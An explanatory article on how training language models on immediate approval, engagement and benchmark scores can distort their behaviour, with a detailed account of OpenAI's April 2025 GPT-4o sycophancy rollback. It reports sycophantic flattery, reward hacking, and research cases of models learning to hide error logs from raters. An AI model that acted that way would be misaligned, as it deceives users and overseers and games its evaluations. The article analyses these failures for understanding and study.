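# How training AI on immediate approval, engagement and test scores shapes its behaviour

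## How does an organisation's goal become an AI's training signal?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, using statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. These models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, as well as coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

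Developers train these systems rather than programming their behaviour rule by rule. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its output scores better on some measure. A company can measure within seconds whether a user liked an answer or whether a piece of code passed its tests, and by the next day whether the user came back. It would take months to learn whether the answer led the user to a worse decision, or whether another programmer could still maintain the code. Companies seldom measure these delayed outcomes, which appear after the user has rated the answer or the code has passed its tests.

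Critics conclude that the industry is building systems that do very well on what it measures immediately but are insensitive to later effects. For that to be true, an organisation's incentives must shape the training signal, the signal must shape the model's behaviour, and the behaviour must leave people worse off later. Any of these steps could fail to hold, and good evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

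### From text predictor to assistant

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of its training material. User approval plays no part at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. If asked a question, it may respond with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

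The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects good answers written by people or existing models and trains the base model to imitate them. This teaches the model the form of a helpful reply, but someone has to supply every example.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The model writes its own answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward signal, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. In practice, developers combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

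Changing the weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for how much users like it, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on liking, A earns 0.75 and B earns 0.72, so training favours A, the more accurate answer. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A earns 0.65 and B earns 0.76, so training favours B. How far the model moves towards B also depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the model away from its starting behaviour and towards higher reward. Developers often limit this movement by penalising drift from the starting model.

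### Where the scores come from

A model writes too many answers during reinforcement learning for people to grade them all, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Raters choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. From these choices, the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point difference in favour of A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point difference to about 88%. The developer then uses these scores as the reward when training the first model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

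In mathematics and programming, the training signal can be more direct because software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent shift to rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that another language model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and that the results combine into a single reward between 0 and 1. A rubric can include a criterion about later effects, such as "mentions the long-term downsides", but the checking model can confirm only that the text mentions them, so the score doesn't reflect whether the user later experiences them.

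All these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something that is wanted but hard to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of how a team at Meta chose one for a chatbot that lets users attach a heart to a reply. The team considered thumbs up and down, whether the user continued the conversation, and whether the user returned the next day. It chose the heart because hearts were plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14.

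That correlation is modest, even with controls for factors such as how many prompts the user sent on the first day. It does not establish that getting users to give more hearts would make them return, much less that returning is good for them.

The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt and reply, and a label for heart or no heart. The label did not reflect anything that happened to the user afterwards. During reinforcement learning, the researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and trained three versions of the model with the predicted heart weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Predicted hearts were a proxy for hearts, hearts for retention, and retention for whatever benefit people get from the product.

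Companies also measure finished models, using A/B tests and benchmarks. In an A/B test, they give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the groups' ratings and engagement metrics, which measure use, such as time spent, conversation length and the share of users who return daily. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, or a public contest between models, with a scoring rule that allows comparison across companies. A company can use one without having customers of its own.

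### Training, selection and publication

An institution's incentives can reach a model by three routes, and they call for different evidence.

The most direct route is through the reward used in training. If a company that wants more approval adds it to the reward, each update will push the model towards approval. OpenAI did this on a large scale, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the company trained its GPT-4o model on a distillation of their choices. Schechner and colleagues give the method's internal name as "local user preference optimization".

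Selection happens after training, when a company compares the metrics of several candidate models and releases the winner. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Its engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that one of these versions then stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

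Selection can favour engaging behaviour even when no reward signal measures engagement. Suppose a team trains ten candidate models only to give correct answers. The models will still differ by accident in warmth, length and how often they end with a question. If the team releases the one with the highest user return rate, it also selects any of these traits that helped bring users back. If return rates follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a trait with a correlation of 0.5 to the return rate will be on average about three quarters of a standard deviation above its own mean. These shifts can accumulate if the winner becomes the starting point for the next update, and an auditor who read only the list of rewards would miss their cause.

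It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Candidates that share most of their training may differ very little, and choosing one per release shapes behaviour much more coarsely than the roughly 10,000 update steps in Meta's reinforcement learning. The April update doesn't show how much selection contributed, because its training also included a reward based on thumbs ratings, which pushed in the same direction. OpenAI doesn't rely only on metrics, since it also runs safety evaluations and has experienced staff try each model by hand. But in April 2025 it launched the update despite some testers' doubts, because users in the A/B test had responded well.

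Meta's heart predictor could help choose which versions of the chatbot to release, as well as train them. Across ten versions, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggested using it, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts.

The remaining route is through published scores, which companies want to advertise. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks models by letting anyone submit a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its organisers let some companies test many variants privately and make only the best performer public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even among 27 equally good variants, luck alone would put the top score about two standard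 deviations above the average. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Such a target affects the model itself, as well as the advertising, once developers train and choose models with the score in mind. They have repeated opportunities to do so, because they typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

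### Why quick signals win

Part of the reason is technical. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many answers, and ratings are plentiful enough to supply them. About one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, but each group in the A/B test had a million prompts and so produced about 1,000 hearts, enough to detect a 10% change in their number. To measure regret or dependence, a company would have to contact people again weeks later and persuade enough of them to answer. It would then have to work out which earlier action caused a later result, a problem called credit assignment. Someone who leaves a job six months after a conversation with a chatbot has probably also talked to a spouse and read job advertisements. Han and colleagues warn that even retention, which a company can observe automatically, is much harder to model than a reaction to a single message.

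Frequent releases make it hard to wait for long-term results. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or one every two to three months. By the time a six-month study of one version ended, about two newer versions would have replaced it.

Financial pressure is another factor. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as counting on another $100 billion from investors while needing to increase subscription revenue to satisfy them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues explain as including one-click feedback from users in place of professional evaluations.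 This is about the closest the public record comes to showing that commercial pressure led to an instruction about training data. The pressure has hardly eased since. TechSpot's *OpenAI is going public and overhauling ChatGPT at the same time* (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, as Anthropic had before it.

When OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts support), engagement fell, and the company spent much of late 2025 looking for ways to raise it again, according to the newsletter Platformer. The company could see the drop in engagement on a dashboard, but not any improvement in the quality of users' decisions.

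OpenAI disputes that it competes for attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to useful things. That is a fair point, but a return rate alone cannot distinguish usefulness from habit or attachment. Tracking a number also doesn't prove that a company trains on it. Most developers disclose little about their training, and the detailed evidence here comes from OpenAI and Meta, much of it through unnamed employees.

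### A weak claim and a strong one

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Applied to AI, the law supports the weak claim that training on a proxy distorts behaviour where the proxy and the goal differ. Most of the time a well-liked answer is also useful, and in those cases the distortion may be negligible. The distortion should appear where a user hopes to hear something false, or where code can pass the tests without solving the problem. To support this claim, researchers need to show that changing the reward changes behaviour in such cases.

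The strong claim is that whole systems become immediate optimisers, very good at what developers measure immediately and insensitive to delayed outcomes in general. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come near it when they write that assistants "get very good at maximizing immediate proxy rewards" while human flourishing "goes unmodeled". But their argument is about personal advice and emotional support, and they accept that immediate judgement works well for clear explanations or working code. Supporting the strong claim would require evidence that systems neglect consequences across many kinds of task, including when the consequences were easy to foresee, even after training on the mixture of rewards that developers actually use.

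The effect of training on an immediate score depends largely on how well the score accounts for future consequences. A doctor grading a medical answer today can mark it down for harm that a patient would suffer next year. OpenAI has worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for evaluating long conversations, and a score of this kind is immediate but reflects thought about later consequences. A thumbs-up from a user who has just heard praise for a bad plan is also immediate, but it doesn't reflect that foresight.

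## Why would immediate rewards produce a system that neglects later consequences?

Some of an answer's value appears only after someone has rated it. Ratings reflect this later value only to the extent that it correlates with what the rater can see. The harm depends on the strength of that correlation and on how strongly the system is optimised for ratings.

### A worked example

The calculation depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers use this penalty because a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and may score very different answers unreliably. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that staying close to the starting model keeps the scores accurate but limits how much the model being trained can learn.

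The standard penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The model that maximises the average reward minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β makes drift cheaper, so it means more optimisation pressure.

Suppose a user describes a flawed plan. The starting model agrees with it 30% of the time and criticises it candidly 70% of the time. Raters give agreement 1.0 and candour 0.5. Candour later saves the user trouble worth a further 1.0, so its total value is 1.5, against 1.0 for agreement. At β = 0.25, training on the raters' scores gives agreement a weight of 0.3 × e^4, or 16.4, and candour a weight of 0.7 × e^2, or 5.2. The trained model therefore agrees 76% of the time (16.4 out of 21.6).

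| | Share of answers that agree | Measured reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| β = 0.25 | 76% | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| β = 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At the higher pressure, the measured reward has risen by half and the total value has fallen by a quarter. The calculation of the shares doesn't include the later benefit of candour, so training would produce exactly the same model if that benefit were 100 instead of 1.

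This is one case of a general rule that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The rule applies to any bounded property of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user or how much good it does later. Training changes the property's average by its covariance with e^(reward/β), divided by the average of e^(reward/β), both calculated over the starting model's answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Under weak pressure, the change is roughly the property's covariance with the reward itself, divided by β. In the example this gives −0.105/0.25, or −0.42, close to the actual fall of 0.46 in the average delayed benefit.

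The same rule can also improve later outcomes. If raters gave candid answers 1.0 and agreeing answers 0.5, the share of candid answers would rise from 70% to about 95% at β = 0.25, and users would get more of the later benefit even though nobody had measured it. If the later benefit were independent of the reward, training would leave its average unchanged, so the system would ignore later consequences without making them worse than the original model did. Training makes them worse only if raters prefer answers that turn out badly.

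### How raters' preferences become sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a false belief the user stated or implied. Under weak pressure, training makes sycophancy more common if answers that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

The increase also depends on how consistently the starting model responds. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost always corrects the user gives training little variation to work on, but strong pressure can still overcome this. If the model in the example had initially agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to 7% at β = 0.25 and to 60% at β = 0.1.

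Average rewards predict a model's behaviour less reliably under strong pressure, because a few answers with very high scores come to dominate. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 2. At β = 1, agreement rises to 62%, since corrections score only 0.2 on average. Under the stronger pressure of β = 0.25, agreement falls to 15%, because the model now mostly gives the excellent corrections. More pressure doesn't always mean more sycophancy, and a developer who tested only a lightly trained model could wrongly predict that it would.

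The difference in rewards comes from raters' comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds and average the results. If raters' preferences fit the formula that the reward model assumes, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds is positive. If the fit is poor, agreement is guaranteed to earn a higher average reward only when the average log-odds exceeds a margin that depends on how poor the fit is.

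Agreement can earn a lower average reward than correction even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than correction's.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They don't test this, but it would be important if true, because thumbs-up ratings and hearts come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

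The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a user's mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar across three public reward models of very different sizes.

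They then optimised more strongly for the reward by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward had been higher for agreement and decreased where it had been higher for correction. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic across all the prompts than it had been before that training.

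This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how large its effect is in commercial systems. The reward favoured correction on most prompts. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have preferred an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. Companies often use much larger reward models, trained on private data. The experiments also measured agreement with false statements, not any resulting harm.

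Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel agreement's advantage and hold its share at 30%. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to earn reward by exploiting the detector's mistakes.

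### Effort moves to measured tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, they consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. If the worker cares only about total effort, a larger bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

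Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when good measures of output exist and the worker responds strongly to incentives. In general, the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. In AI training, the nearest equivalent of a smaller bonus is a larger β or a lower weight on the signal.

One of their cases resembles the problem of delayed outcomes. A worker uses a machine to make goods, and the employer can count the goods but can't tell how the machine's value is changing. Paying a high rate per item encourages the worker to neglect or abuse the machine, so the employer does better to tie pay only weakly to output. A codebase is like the machine in that new features are easy to count, but the growing difficulty of adding more is hard to measure.

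The conclusion depends on the tasks competing. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes further effort on another harder, and complements, where it makes further effort easier. Careful reasoning may make an answer both more convincing now and more useful later. If so, rewarding convincing answers would also increase their later usefulness.

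Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An answer has several qualities, evaluators check only some of them, and the AI divides a limited budget of effort among them all. The AI has partly absorbed the developer's real goals, and a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than those goals, drives its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the AI puts too little effort into the unchecked qualities and that total quality is lower than it could have been.

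The proof doesn't establish how much lower, and a large shift in effort can cause either a small loss or a large one. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluators check only one, which they weight at its true value. An even split of effort is best. With λ at 0.5, the AI puts 80% of its effort into the checked quality and 20% into the other, but total quality falls by only 5% because the extra effort still improves the checked quality. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and total quality falls by 23%.

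Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of interactions to check grows much faster than the number of tools. If evaluation budgets don't keep up, the share of qualities that evaluators check falls towards zero. This is plausible for coding agents, but the loss may not grow as that share falls, since many unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

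### What raters cannot see

In the multitask model, the worker neglects what the employer can't measure. An AI agent may also be able to change what its rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with raters who see only part of what a model did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, they rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and the assistant learns through training to hide failures.

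A rater can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, so the rater assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to prove it did the work by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater, that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs but with some random error, and that training has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, if RLHF settles on a model that is not truly the best, that model must do at least one of two things compared with the best model. It leads raters to overestimate its work by more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or it reduces how much they underestimate its work while making the work itself worse, which it calls overjustification. Neither definition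 requires the model to intend anything.

This framework applies to later consequences because raters can only have beliefs about them. If raters are too optimistic about plans they enjoy reading, training will favour enjoyable plans. Under the framework, immediate ratings would lead training to the right behaviour if raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about the results, even without seeing the outcome. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, though expert raters presumably come closer to it than most users do.

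A developer who knows what raters believe can partly correct for their limited view. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because, when a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the rater, no number of comparisons can show which one the rater would want.

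### Short horizons and missing measurements

A reward signal can leave out an effect either because its horizon is too short to include it or because the effect isn't measured at all. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value. At 0, only the present step counts. Discounting doesn't explain hidden error messages, because the failure has already happened when the rater reads the log. Nor does it explain convoluted code, which is hard to maintain from the moment the model writes it. A reviewer could mark the code down the same day, so better measurement would help even if the discount factor stayed the same.

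A company could also train on a long-term measure, such as whether users were still active after six months, and still be unable to tell whether they returned because the system was useful or because they had become dependent on it.

The problems occur together partly because, as Anderson and colleagues note, feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the horizon grows. Methods that lengthen the horizon therefore also have to solve this measurement problem.

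### How selection can reward influence over users

Some researchers have proposed short horizons as a possible source of some protection, because a system that counts only the present step gains nothing by making its users easier to please later.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that this protection can fail. In their simple game, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, intending the learner to maximise only the current round's reward and therefore defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it stands for any investment in changing the learner's future surroundings.

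Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward and the discount factor had not changed. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores at selection, so their copies spread.

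Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Its users became more interested in whatever type of article it put at the top, and they used the service more if they liked that article and less if they didn't. The outer loop selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Compared with ordinary training, it produced accurate recommenders sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Selecting for accuracy rewards a recommender for understanding its users better, but also for making them more predictable.

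The researchers designed the simulated users in this toy experiment to be changeable, so some drift was certain, and the outer loop increased it only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investments, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the recommender. The outer loop was not always necessary to produce the problem, since Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, settled into cooperation in three of five runs without it.

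Choosing chatbot releases by their return rate is also an outer loop, though probably a much weaker one. In the simple tests, Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more likely, whereas companies compare few versions at long intervals. If the effect did occur, the system would respond to later consequences, but only those that raised the return rate, so it wouldn't strictly be an immediate optimiser.

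### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof assumes that evaluators miss at least one quality that matters, that effort is limited, and that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. The last assumption excludes cases where effort spent on one quality also improves a related, unchecked one. Wang and Huang accept that this can happen, but say that it reduces the distortion without removing it.

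They also consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension. That is correct, but it may be the right dimension. A score that weighted every quality at its true value would still be a single number, and in their model an AI that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. So how many things an evaluator reports matters less than whether the score rises and falls with everything of value, including the consequences a competent rater can foresee.

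Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* examines another proof that proxies fail, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They showed in 2020 that if everything competes for the same resources, maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. They concluded that optimisation would eventually do harm. Neth objects that this follows only if the omitted features can fall low enough. The condition behind their result also excludes any case where things can get only so bad.

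Maximising a proxy can be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, both of which use up limited resources, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leaves beauty at 0 and happiness at about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain from 2 of each. Neth proposes a more modest condition for harm. Some omitted feature must start above its minimum, and every outcome that reduces it to the minimum must be worse than the starting point. Even then, the harm is certain only in the long run, and the theory doesn't predict how soon it comes.

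The starting point also matters in AI training, because an untrained assistant gives many useless answers. Suppose the model in the worked example begins with 50% useless answers, worth nothing now or later, 35% candid ones and 15% that agree. The total value is 0.68. It rises to 1.07 at β = 0.25, mostly because useless answers have nearly disappeared, then falls to 1.01 at β = 0.1. Training on approval has made this model much better than it was, even though it now agrees with almost everything. A model that gave only candid answers would have a total value of 1.5.

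Other work finds the same rise and fall. In a small numerical model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 as pressure increases, then drops to 0.40. With a different proxy, it falls from the start. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a performance bound implying that pressure should be as high as possible when the reward model is accurate, but at some intermediate level when it is inaccurate. The amount of error is not enough to determine that level. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful, while others slow training even though they leave the ranking of models unchanged.

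A proxy is therefore good enough if it tracks true value among the answers that training makes common, and if the developer stops in time. Neth suggests that developers optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. To do this, they need to know when things are getting worse. They can often detect rambling answers or broken code within days. When outcomes are delayed, the evidence may arrive only after the company has replaced the model. Until then, the measured reward may keep rising, as it does throughout the worked example.

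## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up ratings?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* that the model would be better at scientific problems and that "subtle changes" would make it more proactive in conversation. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A week after the rollout, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

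The update included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The episode is probably the best-documented case of a commercial chatbot changing after its maker trained it on users' approval. OpenAI published two explanations within days. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed what happened for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. The company and the employees agree on the main events but disagree about how clearly staff had seen the problem beforehand.

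### What changed in training

OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. The April update included the thumbs reward, fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The thumbs reward had a sensible purpose, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

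The formula for training with a drift penalty shows how this could happen. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, the primary signal scores candid answers 0.2 higher than flattering ones, and β is 0.05. Training then cuts flattery to 0.2%. Now suppose the thumbs reward reduces that difference in score by 0.12, and some other change reduces it by another 0.12. Either change alone leaves flattery at about 2%, which a small test could easily miss. Together they raise it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because when changes to the reward are added together, their effects on the odds of flattery multiply.

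### What the tests could detect

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which check a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

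OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding it. The rule had little effect on the release decision because nobody had turned it into a test that a model could fail.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to training, and users' choices between pairs of answers. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups tends to do well in a test that counts them, whether it earns them through usefulness or flattery. The test's other main measure was how much people used the product. According to four employees, a candidate called HH did best both on approval and on how likely users were to come back daily.

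OpenAI wrote that some of the staff who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was "slightly off". It said they were more concerned about tone and style, and that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

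Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but never recorded it as a reason to stop the release. The difference still matters because it affects whether OpenAI missed the fault or saw it and went ahead. OpenAI accepts that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It has also said it was wrong to launch despite its testers' doubts.

### The rollback

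Users began mocking the update almost immediately. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

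The public objected to the model even though the A/B testers had liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the company's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Another possible reason is that A/B testers were reacting to answers about themselves and their own ideas, while people on social media were laughing at the praise ChatGPT gave to others.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes close to the critics' view of the industry. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

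But detecting this fault did not require a longer-term measure. The tone team noticed it before release by reading answers, and users noticed it within two days. OpenAI could have caught it with a different immediate measure, such as a sycophancy score, or by giving its testers' judgement more weight. Measuring long-term satisfaction might not reveal the harm, since someone flattered for six months might be very satisfied.

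### How much of the fault came from the thumbs ratings?

OpenAI didn't publish a test of each change separately. Measuring the effect of the thumbs reward would require training otherwise identical versions with and without it and comparing how often they flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined HH and found that its training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This fits OpenAI's statement that feedback amplified the problem, but it leaves out the other changes the company thought might have contributed.

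The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back to an earlier version would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI kept GG as the default.

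OpenAI says the April update introduced the thumbs reward. If so, GG became sycophantic without it, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's training on users' choices between pairs of answers probably contributed too. Schechner and colleagues report that this training began before GPT-4o's release in 2024. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected in LM Arena's public votes. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

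Users' choices between answers are another form of immediate approval, so the employees' account makes it more likely that training on approval contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and less likely that the thumbs buttons were the main cause. It doesn't prove either point. People may have preferred the early versions because their answers were clearer, and pretraining or imitation of flattering examples could also have made the model agreeable.

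### Slower harms went unmeasured

OpenAI removed HH within days, but the version it restored remained the default for months. That spring and summer, some people spent many hours a day with ChatGPT and came to believe that they had made world-changing discoveries or could contact spirits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

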